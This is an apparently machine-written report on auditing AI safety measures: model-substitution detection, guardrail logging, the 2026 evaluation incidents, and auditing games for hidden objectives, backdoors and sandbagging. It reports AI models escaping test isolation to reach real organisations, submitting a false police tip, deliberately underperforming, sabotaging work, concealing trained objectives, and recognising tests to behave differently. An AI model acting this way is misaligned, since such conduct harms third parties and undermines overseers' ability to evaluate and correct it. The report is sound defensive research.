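Sharma and colleagues could not determine why the disclaimers disappeared. Developers may have removed them deliberately because users found them annoying, or their loss may have been a side effect of training for other purposes. The study also can't show what patients saw on the companies' websites, where a permanent notice under the text box could serve the same purpose. The researchers recommended that future work compare the websites with the access route used in the study.

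This difference became disputed before the US midterm elections of November 2026. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reported on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

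Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that some key safeguards may not have been active because part of the test used its API. The nonprofit said it had compared Claude's answers through the API and the website in a separate internal study and found them similar. This is the right check, but its value depends on the sample size. The testers would have needed about 300 questions on each to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the error rate from 33% through the API to 23% on the website.

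Auditors can test some safeguards only on the access route where the company promised them. *AI Election Policy* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026) lists what AI companies had said about elections. Anthropic promised, among other things, a banner directing users to TurboVote, a voting information service. An auditor can ask a voting question on the website and see whether the banner appears. Even if it does, the auditor has to check the answer above it, since a user may read a wrong deadline and ignore the link.

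NPR's own reporters found another reason to test chatbots the way people use them. Posing as voters with different views, they asked five chatbots whom to vote for, and all five declined at first. When the reporters said they were in a hurry and asked for a quick list, four gave one. An automated test that sent each chatbot only one question would have passed all five.

### Detecting a changed or substituted model

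An outside test's result applies only to the model that answered that day, and providers can change models without telling anyone. Some changes are accidental. In 2025, bugs at Anthropic degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks. That same year, Grok's developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees and a bad update for three improper changes to Grok's standing instructions on X. A provider might also save money by answering some requests with a cheaper model, which could have weaker safety training.

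*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a very cheap way to detect changes to a model. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after calculating a probability for every possible token. Some providers report the highest of these probabilities on request. The researchers sent the letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and recorded the reported probabilities.

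The numbers vary slightly even when nothing has changed, partly because other customers' requests affect the calculation. The test therefore compares the averages of two batches of replies. It then mixes the batches, splits them at random many times, and counts how often a random split produces a gap as large as the one between the original batches. If that almost never happens, something has probably changed. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

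For more than four months, the researchers monitored 189 endpoints, each one provider's connection to one model. They used a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms and found 37 suspected changes. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details. The method can't tell whether a change came from a new model or new hardware. It also has limited coverage, since only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, supplied the probabilities it requires.

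A newer method needs only the text of the reply. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, searched for prompts on which two tokens are almost equally likely to come first. With randomness set to its minimum, most prompts produce the same first token every time, but these prompts produce sometimes one token and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing. If both tokens are equally likely, three replies to one prompt will match by chance a quarter of the time, but this will happen on all of five prompts only about once in a thousand times.

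The researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One provider's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the provider redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. The other seven remain unconfirmed, though a related entry in the same changelog may explain two of them.

Both methods compare a service with its own past, so they can't reveal that a provider was using the wrong model from the start. Detecting this requires a copy of the advertised model. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) run that model on their own computer and calculate how improbable each of the provider's answers would be if the model had written it. Honest providers use different settings, for example for how much randomness they allow, but these differences shift all the answers together. The test corrects for this shift and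 then counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations from normal. A count above a threshold of five to eight in 200 answers, depending on the setup, suggests that another model wrote some of them.

On 26 honest endpoints, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When a substitute model wrote 10% of the answers, 200 requests were enough to detect it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Two older tests, calibrated to tolerate the same honest differences, detected nothing at this level in the settings where they were compared. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API fees. The test was weaker when the substitute was closely related to the advertised model. With long answers from one deployment of the previous version, it almost never detected the substitution, even with 400 requests.

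A positive result justifies questioning the provider but doesn't prove fraud. The test flagged one provider in 79% to 99% of audits because the provider added its own standing instructions, which it had openly documented. False alarms also accumulate with repeated testing. At a false-alarm rate of 3.5%, an auditor who tested an honest provider daily would get about 13 a year.

These methods don't detect changes to a separate guardrail, because the reply to "x" stays the same when an operator switches off a content filter outside the model. They are more useful for deciding when to run the 23 safety probes, since running them after each detected change costs much less than running them every day.

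Providers can also make outside testing harder. A provider that recognises the monitoring prompts could send them to the original model and everything else to a substitute. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, therefore argue for prompts that, unlike the letter "x", look like ordinary traffic. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter. This may have been unrelated to monitoring, but it ruled out one-token checks there.

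### When the hidden change is a safety measure

In September 2025, some ChatGPT users who had chosen GPT-4o, an older model that many of them found warmer, noticed that a different model was answering some of their emotional messages. ChatGPT displayed no notice of the switch in the conversation. Many users were angry, partly because they were paying for access to GPT-4o.

OpenAI had disclosed the plan in a blog post on 2 September, where most users would not see it. It wrote that it would soon route some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. It said it was doing this because reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate. A week before the post, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide had sued the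 company. After the complaints, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the system decided separately for each message whether to switch models, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

The routing may well have protected people, and there is a case for keeping the exact triggers private, since users determined to avoid the safer model could reword their messages. But that doesn't justify hiding the switch to that model. A notice beside the answer would have revealed little about the triggers, and users would have known why the tone had changed.

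An auditor could easily miss a rule like this, because a substitution test that sends only neutral prompts would never trigger it, just as laboratory tests never triggered Volkswagen's dirtier mode. The auditor would have to send pairs of messages from the same account, one neutral and one emotional, and check which model answered each. If different models answered, the auditor would know that a rule existed, but would still need the company's explanation or internal records to learn its purpose.

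### Which layer refused, and for whom

A refusal doesn't show whether the model's training or a guardrail stopped the request. If either is missing, that may matter only when somebody finds a way around the other. In *Peering Behind the Shield*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) showed that outsiders can sometimes identify which guardrail a service uses, though this knowledge can help attackers as well as auditors. An outside auditor should usually report only whether the service as a whole stopped the request.

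Even that finding may apply only to the auditor's account, since an operator can recognise a test from the account name, the payment card, the network address or a burst of similar questions. Auditors can make this harder by using ordinary-looking accounts, and can check for it by having volunteers run the same probes from their own accounts. If one of 23 probes gets through on the auditor's account and nine of 23 on a volunteer's, a gap that large would occur by chance only about once in a hundred comparisons. The gap could still have an innocent cause, such as a feature flag or a difference in region, so the auditor should match the two accounts as closely as possible before accusing anyone.

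Once an audit is published, the operator can block the exact prompts in the report without fixing the underlying fault. To detect this, an auditor can write twice as many prompts as the first round needs, use a random half, and keep the rest private. If the published prompts are blocked a month later but the private ones still get through, the operator has blocked the examples without fixing the safety function.

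## Using logs and incident records

An outside test can show only what a service does today. An auditor needs records to find out whether its filter was off last March, and the operator has to start keeping them before anyone knows what the auditor will ask.

### What to record

The table lists six kinds of entry that an auditor can use to work out whether a safety function was on. The examples are invented and show one morning of entries for a chatbot's filter.

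| Kind of entry | Example |
|---|---|
| State | 09:00, web app, Japan: on, blocks at medium and above |
| Change, and who made it | 09:42, K. Mori raised the threshold to high |
| Demand | 09:47, request 5521 rated medium for violence |
| Suppressed action | 09:47, request 5521 allowed, below threshold |
| Heartbeat (a regular signal that the function is alive) | 09:48, classifier rated a sample text in 40 milliseconds |
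| Action | 09:51, request 5530 rated high for violence and blocked |

An auditor can work out from these entries that the classifier was working and that request 5521 got through because an employee had raised the threshold five minutes earlier. Without the second entry, the same request would look like a classifier fault. If ten people share one administrator account, though, the log can't show which of them made the change.

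Suppressed actions are probably the easiest events for engineers to forget to log, because nothing happened. If Uber's test cars had recorded only their braking, investigators would have found it very hard to discover that the software had detected an emergency and then waited one second.

Better logging can't make the demand entries complete, because a filter records only the demands it detects. If the classifier rates a violent text as safe, the log shows an ordinary request.

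A heartbeat, a signal sent at regular intervals, limits how long a failure can go unnoticed. Suppose it stops at 02:10 and resumes at 05:40 on a service that receives 50,000 requests a day, of which the filter normally blocks 0.4%. The filter may have been off for three and a half hours, during which about 7,300 requests arrived and it would normally have blocked about 29. The classifier itself has to generate the signal as it checks requests, because a server can report a healthy status with no filter attached. A separate program has to detect missing heartbeats, because a filter that has stopped running can't send an alert.

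### When the number of blocks falls

A filter can send its heartbeat on time and still have the wrong settings, so the operator should also watch how often it blocks requests. In the same example, the filter normally blocks 200 of 50,000 requests a day. If requests are independent, the daily count has a standard deviation of √(50,000 × 0.004 × 0.996), or about 14, and on most days it will be between 172 and 228. A day with 120 blocks is more than five standard deviations below normal, which would almost never happen by chance alone.

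Something has changed, but it may not be the filter. For example, one user who accounted for 80 blocks a day may have given up. Real requests arrive in clusters like this, so the operator should measure the spread from past days instead of trusting the formula. If past counts have had a standard deviation of 30, a day with 120 blocks will occur by chance about every nine months, but it still justifies an hour of investigation.

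A total can also hide a local failure. If the filter stops working in a region with a tenth of the traffic, the daily count of blocks falls from 200 to 180, but a working filter also has a day that low about once every two weeks. A separate count for that region would fall from 20 blocks a day to none, which is practically impossible by chance if the filter is working.

Finer counts produce more false alarms. If the traffic is spread evenly over the 48 configurations from the earlier example, each has about four blocks a day. A working configuration then has a day without blocks about once in two months, so across all 48 the operator would get a false alarm roughly every other day. Waiting for two days in a row without blocks cuts the false alarms to about four a year but delays finding a real failure by a day.

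The operator should compare each day's counts with a fixed baseline as well as with the previous week's. A count that falls by 1% a day never looks unusual compared with the week before, but it halves in ten weeks.

### Silence from a detector

For a function that rarely acts, a count of zero may mean that there was no danger or that the detector is dead.

If a small service's filter blocks about one request every ten days, a working filter will go 30 days without a block about 5% of the time. Suppose the operator thought there was a 2% chance that the filter had already failed when the 30 days began. After 30 days without a block, that chance rises to about 29%. The operator has good reason to worry, but the filter is still more likely to be working than not.

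An operator can find out much faster whether a filter has failed by planting a test case, which is a request that should trigger the filter. The operator sends it through the live service and later removes it from the counts. Suppose a working filter blocks 95% of planted requests. If the filter blocks the first one, it is working. If the request gets through, the chance that the filter has failed rises from 29% to 89%, and a second miss raises it above 99%. Nothing in the request should reveal that it is a test.

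### Test machines that were not cut off from the internet

In 2026 Anthropic ran some tests of its models' hacking skills on machines that it believed had no internet connection. The machines were connected because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that had built the tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the first cases Anthropic found, in which its models gained access to the real systems of three organisations.

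The models ran without the filters that normally block hacking because Anthropic wanted to measure what they could do. Isolation was the protection used in place of the filters. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company later acknowledged that it had been relying largely on this one layer.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Earliest known incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its own models had broken out of an isolated test environment |
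| 23 July | Anthropic starts to review 141,006 test runs and stops all its cybersecurity tests |
| 24 July | It has found three incidents, the earliest from April |
| 27 July | It informs Irregular and contacts the three organisations |
| August | It finds a fourth incident, the one from January |
| 9 September | It reports on a search of about 481 million transcripts |

Anthropic began the review because another company had publicly reported a problem of its own, not because an alarm had gone off. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about the open connection, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed anything either.

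The evidence had been in the transcripts, the step-by-step records of each test. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. The three incidents in the July report involved only six of 141,006 runs, so a random sample of 1% would have had a 6% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 10% a 47% chance. For a 95% chance, reviewers would have needed to sample about 39% of all runs, and they would also have had to recognise the incidents in the transcripts.

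Network logs would have been easier to use. A sealed test machine should connect only to the model, so any other connection is a warning. Anthropic wrote that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped. It now asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation, which amounts to a trigger test. Anthropic has also added a monitor that blocks a model's action, ends the task and alerts a person if the model unexpectedly gets internet access.

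The July review was also incomplete. According to Anthropic's September report, an AI agent searching for relevant transcripts missed a set from machines that also had internet access. Staff discovered the omission while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. A company that has to give its records to an outsider has to find out what records it holds, and in this case doing so uncovered an incident at least six months old.

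Anthropic then ran a much wider search. It scanned all 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

Finding the four known cases again is a useful check, because they served as planted test cases. But with so few cases, a search that caught only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 20.

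Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the incidents. Monitors that review a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed one, because the reasoning described the setting as a simulation and the monitors treated that description as accurate. An auditor should therefore prefer a record that the monitored system did not write, such as the network log.

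### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July, five days before that review began, a different automated test sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The test had a Claude model try out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The review covered only cybersecurity tests, so it could not have found the tip.

According to the dates in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, after 72 days, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports. Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, so a monitor that noticed submitted forms could have saved more than two months, while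 telling the police at once would have saved only nine days. Legal duties to report an incident also begin only once a company knows of it, as The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out.

The police also had a record of the tip. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, reports that they were unaware of it until Anthropic told them, and then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. The spam marking limited the harm by keeping the tip from investigators, but it also left the police's only evidence where nobody was looking for misbehaving AI.

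Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers this kind of case among others and rates their real-world impact as minimal. The company has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the company's new measures blocked every reported case in a trial. That is reassuring about repeats of those cases, but less so about new ones, because Anthropic already knew about the cases it tested.

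### Inputs that nobody may read

Heartbeats, counts and planted cases all work without anyone reading users' messages. But checking whether a filter judged real messages correctly normally requires someone to read them, and they may contain medical details, passwords or trade secrets. Some AI services promise customers that they will keep no data, or restrict when staff may look at it. The operator can then see that the filter allowed a request but not whether it should have. Planted cases help only partly, because users also send messages the operator didn't think to test.

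Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, tried having a second model do the checking. The method works as follows:

1. Run the guardrail on public collections of texts that people have already labelled as harmful or harmless, and note which of its decisions are wrong.
2. Use these examples to teach a second model to predict, from a text and the guardrail's decision, whether the decision is right.
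3. Let the second model score decisions on private messages, which no person sees.

The Microsoft researchers used 13 public datasets and three guardrails. They held back one dataset at a time and trained the second model on the rest, to simulate the move from test data to unfamiliar traffic. The last column of the table gives the result for the best version of the second model. A model that accepted every guardrail decision would score the same as the guardrail.

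| Guardrail | Guardrail's decisions that were right | Second model's verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 58% | 84% |
| Qwen3Guard | 68% | 79% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 69% | 83% |

The second model found 72% of Granite Guardian's wrong decisions. Scores from another version could also sort decisions by risk. The 36% of Qwen3Guard's decisions with the lowest risk had an error rate of 10%, compared with 32% for all its decisions. An operator could accept those and send the rest to a slower, more thorough automated check.

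Even in the best case, the second model's stated confidence was off by about 20 percentage points on average, so Faulkner and colleagues recommend using the scores to rank decisions, not to measure the guardrail's overall accuracy. They did not test the method on live traffic or on the closed commercial guardrails they intend it for.

Errors may be harder to find in live traffic, because most of it is harmless. Suppose that 1% of a guardrail's 50,000 daily decisions are wrong, and that the second model catches 72% of these but also flags 10% of the correct decisions. It would flag about 5,300 decisions a day, of which 360, or 7%, would be wrong. In the experiment with Granite Guardian, the best version brought no improvement on two datasets, one of which was the only entirely harmless dataset.

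Some customers do not allow even a model to read their messages. For these customers, the researchers removed personal information, reduced each text to a string of 3,072 ones and zeros, and added random noise. Using only these strings, the second model did between half a point worse and three points better than trusting every decision. For now, an operator under this restriction has to rely mostly on counts and planted cases.

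### When the record itself fails

Records may be deleted before anyone needs them. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, and investigators could not hear what the crew had said because the cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours and nobody had stopped it in time. Software logs can be lost in the same way, over weeks or months. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after 90 days, the record of the January incident would have been gone by early May, three months before anyone looked for it. A 30-day limit would also have erased the transcript of the police tip.

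Keeping everything for years would conflict with users' privacy, but settings, changes, heartbeats and daily counts contain no messages. The operator can keep these for the life of the system and delete the messages after a few weeks.

People can also alter or delete log entries. Numbering the entries in sequence makes a missing one visible, and keeping a copy on a system that the filter's administrators can't edit preserves the original record if someone switches the filter off and then edits the log to hide it.

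When only the maker holds the log, everyone else depends on what the maker kept and chooses to hand over. NHTSA could not count Tesla's crashes in fog, partly because of gaps in Tesla's data. A company that rents a model can reduce this dependence by logging each request and response itself. It should keep the full safety ratings as well as the response code, because Microsoft's service, for example, returns the usual success code when its filter is down.

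A complete log is useless if nobody reads it, as with Uber's videos of its drivers, or if nobody is required to act on a finding, as with the 1995 evaluation on Guam. Logs go unread partly because there is too much to read. At one minute each, one person would need about 77 working years to read the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's first scan flagged. Anthropic also found that its staff had sometimes dismissed valid warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, which kept those tasks in use for longer.

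An auditor can test the people who read the logs in the same way as the filter. Airports test their screeners by projecting pictures of weapons onto the X-ray images of real bags and checking whether the screener stops the belt. The operator of a chatbot could plant a false log entry showing that someone switched the filter off on a Sunday night, and measure how long it takes for anyone to ask about it.

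## Searching a trained model for hidden behaviour

A log records what a model has done, so it can't reveal a harmful rule that hasn't yet affected its behaviour. Reading the code exposed Volkswagen's defeat device, but it doesn't help with a language model, whose rules are in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model's answers score well. Attestation can prove which weights are running but not what rules they contain.

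A model can acquire a concealed objective if the people or programs that grade its answers prefer agreeable ones. It may learn to please the grader instead of being accurate, and the two behaviours look alike in most conversations.

Training can also make a model behave harmfully when it encounters a trigger, which can be a word or a circumstance. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained models to be helpful in tests and harmful when a trigger appeared, such as the current year in the standing instructions. The behaviour persisted through further safety training. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that such a trigger can look entirely harmless.

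Operators often train a model further on their own material, which can also weaken its safety training. Betley and colleagues showed in *Nature* in January 2026 that training on a narrow task can make a model misbehave broadly. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark of models with planted triggers, reports that the models also became more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. No setting changes when this happens, so operators should repeat the safety tests after any further training.

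### The 2025 auditing game

To find out whether auditors could detect a concealed objective, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, gave a model one on purpose. It concerned the reward model, a second AI model that scores a chatbot's answers during training in place of human judges. The researchers, mostly from Anthropic, prepared the chatbot as follows:

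1. They invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate.
2. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on fictional documents that presented these errors as real.
3. They trained it to exploit 47 of the errors. It then exploited the other five as well, and new ones that they introduced during testing, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models.
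4. They trained it not to admit this aim, because it otherwise did so readily.

Four teams who knew none of this then examined the model. Three could also search a representative sample of its training data. After an open-ended first stage, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason. The three teams with the data succeeded and the fourth failed.

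Ordinary conversation with the model revealed odd behaviour, such as including chocolate in a sushi recipe, but no good explanation for it. The model rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When auditors supplied the opening words of a supposedly private note, the model sometimes continued with a reminder to avoid mentioning reward models.

The best team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features, each usually active for one recognisable subject. The team entered a sentence about an AI model with "potentially concerning behaviors" and searched the features it activated until one led to the documents about reward models. This took one researcher 90 minutes. Anyone who found the documents could read the list of errors there, or prompt the model to list everything it had learned about them.

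The main objection is that this success depended on the documents. Marks and colleagues later found that a plain search of the training data for the same sentence worked equally well, so the tool may not have extracted a secret from the model. They also warned that a real model may have no small set of documents that explains its faults. A commenter on the Alignment Forum suggested that much of the method might fail if a model learned its objective through rewards alone. Marks replied that the documents were plausibly quite important. Even without a prompt, the model revealed information about the invented errors in 2.4% of its outputs, and Marks expected almost none if the documents had been part of the much larger text used in its initial training.

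The comparison between teams is also weak evidence about the effect of data access. If one of the four teams was going to fail regardless of access, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without the data.

Searching the training data for a chocolate omelette finds only recipes, but the sparse autoencoder showed that some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe were about reward-model errors. The researchers switched those features on and off and established that they caused the chocolate to appear. An auditor with inside access could use this method to trace odd behaviour to its cause, but someone has to notice the behaviour first.

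### Automated auditors

A human team can play such a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that can play it repeatedly. One agent found the hidden objective in 13% of its attempts and tended to stick with an early guess. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. At least one of four independent attempts would be right 43% of the time, so part of the difficulty may be recognising the right answer among many wrong ones. The developers used this game while building the agent, which may have inflated the results. Another agent, which holds hundreds of conversations in parallel, found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review its output.

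*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditors on 56 models, made by planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversation. Others appear only in particular situations. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

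| Tools or models | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat and results from a ready-made set of test scenarios | 30.9% |
| Chat and text completion, with another model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Easiest type of model, average across tools | 51.3% |
| Hardest type of model, average across tools | 22.2% |

Steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it writes, often made models claim faults they did not have, and the agent then pursued these false leads. In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format and sometimes reveals what it would withhold as an assistant. Text completion counts as outside access, but ordinary chatbot customers usually can't use it.

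Tools that require inside access raised the success rate only from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, and lowered it by almost four percentage points on models trained more strongly against admitting their hidden behaviour. This may reflect the agent more than the tools, since it often ignored or misread what it had. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. However, with a sparse autoencoder, it found one model's bias against AI regulation in eight of 16 runs, compared with one of 16 without it.

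These rates don't measure false alarms, because the scoring ignores wrong guesses. An operator would soon lose patience with an auditor who made ten accusations and got nine wrong.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested an audit on three saboteur models and two benign ones. They trained the first three to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, but not to hide it. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher reviewed the results for up to two hours and classified all five models correctly.

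Working alone, the automated auditor identified only one of the three sabotaging models. It almost always flagged the incriminating conversations individually, but they didn't stand out in its averages and overall summaries because the benign models also behaved somewhat erratically. An auditor should therefore read the worst conversations as well as the average scores. The experiment can't show how well the same audit would work on a model that conceals its sabotage.

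### Detecting deliberate underperformance

A model might also hide an ability. Developers decide which safeguards a model needs partly by testing what it can do, so a model that deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging, could be deployed with too few safeguards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the input contained a hidden password. The other three were benign, but two of them had odd habits, such as switching languages, that might attract suspicion.

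A second team had 160 person-hours to find the underperforming models. It read transcripts, varied the prompts and used probes, simple classifiers for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. In a second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The table also includes an easier trial game and, for comparison, Anthropic's game with the saboteurs.

| Game | Models with a planted fault that the auditors flagged | Benign models that they flagged |
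|---|---|---|
| AISI, trial game | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| AISI, phase one | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| AISI, phase two | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Anthropic, overt saboteurs | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |

After phase one, the AISI auditors were confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two underperforming models. Cedar had learned to imitate a weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural. Yew was a small, benign model padded to look larger, and the auditors found its genuine weakness suspicious. The probes correctly flagged Cedar, but the auditors did not trust them, partly because the probes also reacted to harmless habits such as double negatives.

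In phase two, the auditors trained models on a single correct answer to a test question. Cedar's scores jumped, which exposed it as an underperforming model. The auditors ran out of time to do the same with the other underperforming model, but later analysis showed that this step would have raised its score on a hacking test by 35 percentage points. One benign model also improved by ten points on a science test, so a jump is not proof. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing underperformance is easier than detecting it, and recommend that developers do this kind of training before relying on a test of dangerous abilities. They give no general detection rates, because they had one team of auditors and only ten models across both games.

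*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) gives firmer figures for a statistical test that checks whether a model's pattern of results is unusual compared with those of 171 genuine models. With a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of genuine models, the test flagged 80% to 100% of runs with targeted underperformance. When underperformance was spread evenly across the test, it flagged 18%, 20% or 70% of runs, depending on how the researchers framed the task. The lowest of these rates is not far above the 10% false-alarm rate. Even for targeted underperformance, if one model in 50 underperforms and the test flags 90% of them, only about one flagged model in six would actually be underperforming.

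Asking the model is not a reliable alternative. In *Did you lie?* (2026), an ordinary Llama model with 70 billion weights wrongly answered yes to three of 11 questions about whether it underperforms on tests, and a smaller Llama model wrongly answered yes to six. Three other ordinary models made no such errors. In the AISI game, the underperforming models did not incriminate themselves more often than the benign ones.

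*Propensities Please* (2026) describes a more informative comparison. Testers repeat questions that a model has already answered correctly, but first tell it that one more right answer will lead to the removal of its dangerous abilities. If the model now gets them wrong, this shows that it might underperform under pressure, but not that it did so in any particular test.

### Searching for triggers

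An auditor can't find a trigger by trying every phrase. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word sequences, and testing them all at a million a second would take about four years.

A Microsoft scanner narrows the search without being given the trigger or the behaviour it causes. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models (88%) in which a trigger produced a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 20%. The models had at most 14 billion weights, and the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context, such as a topic or a date.

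Other methods come close without finding the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model that turned abusive after a marker containing the word "deployment". The method produced similar phrases. None of them set off the abuse, but an auditor would have known from them where to look. In *ToxScreen*, three automated search methods never recovered a planted trigger and found general jailbreaks instead. Ranking candidate phrases by their effect did recover the trigger whenever it worked well, but this requires the trigger to be among the candidates already.

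An operator could instead watch for the moment when a trigger takes effect. In controlled experiments, probes gave a higher score to a model about to misbehave than to one behaving normally in more than 99% of comparisons. The operator wouldn't need to know the trigger, but would need access to the model's internals while it is in use.

### When a model recognises a test

Most of these methods work only if the model behaves the same way during an audit as it does in use. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that this model showed awareness of being tested about 13% of the time, for example by writing "I think you're testing me". When Anthropic suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests much less and in some cases misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so test recognition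 explained only part of its improvement over them.

Counting such remarks misses cases where the model recognises a test without saying so. Anthropic has therefore also examined internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of its findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports this unspoken recognition in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. In its report on the later Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic again called the rates significant and "not always verbalized". The problem extends beyond one company's models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that probes could tell test prompts from real ones in all six models it studied, although the weakest separation was modest. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model because the model referred to being tested so often.

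A model can recognise a test without mentioning it or acting on it, as *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out. Evidence on whether recognition changes behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding or removing remarks about tests in a model's written reasoning changed how often it acted covertly, and another, on openly available models, in which such edits had at most small effects on the answers.

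Mythos Preview's clear remarks about tests came mainly in extreme scenarios, such as being told that a misaligned AI had stolen it, and in scenarios that openly suggested a test. If recognition occurred at random instead, a rate of 29% would do little damage, since an audit of 2,100 conversations would still have about 1,490 useful ones. But suppose 100 of the conversations offer a serious temptation, and the model would misbehave in 20% of those it treated as real. If it treated all 100 as real, a clean result would be practically impossible. If it recognises 95 as tests and behaves well in those, only five are informative, and the chance of a clean result rises to 33%. An auditor should therefore report the recognition rate for the most serious scenarios separately.

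More realistic tests make models less likely to suspect that they are being tested. AISI's simulation of a coding agent working inside an AI company substantially reduced how often models considered this possibility, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic bases some scenarios on real internal transcripts, but accepts that its models may recognise tests more often than it can measure.

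Monitoring a model while it works avoids some of the problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring found no deliberate underperformance. It also reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the best of the models Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

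### Planted and natural faults

Researchers plant faults in models mainly because they cannot calculate a detection rate without knowing which models are faulty. Planted faults are also realistic for one kind of threat, since a malicious developer who trained a model to deceive its evaluators would be planting a fault in much the same way.

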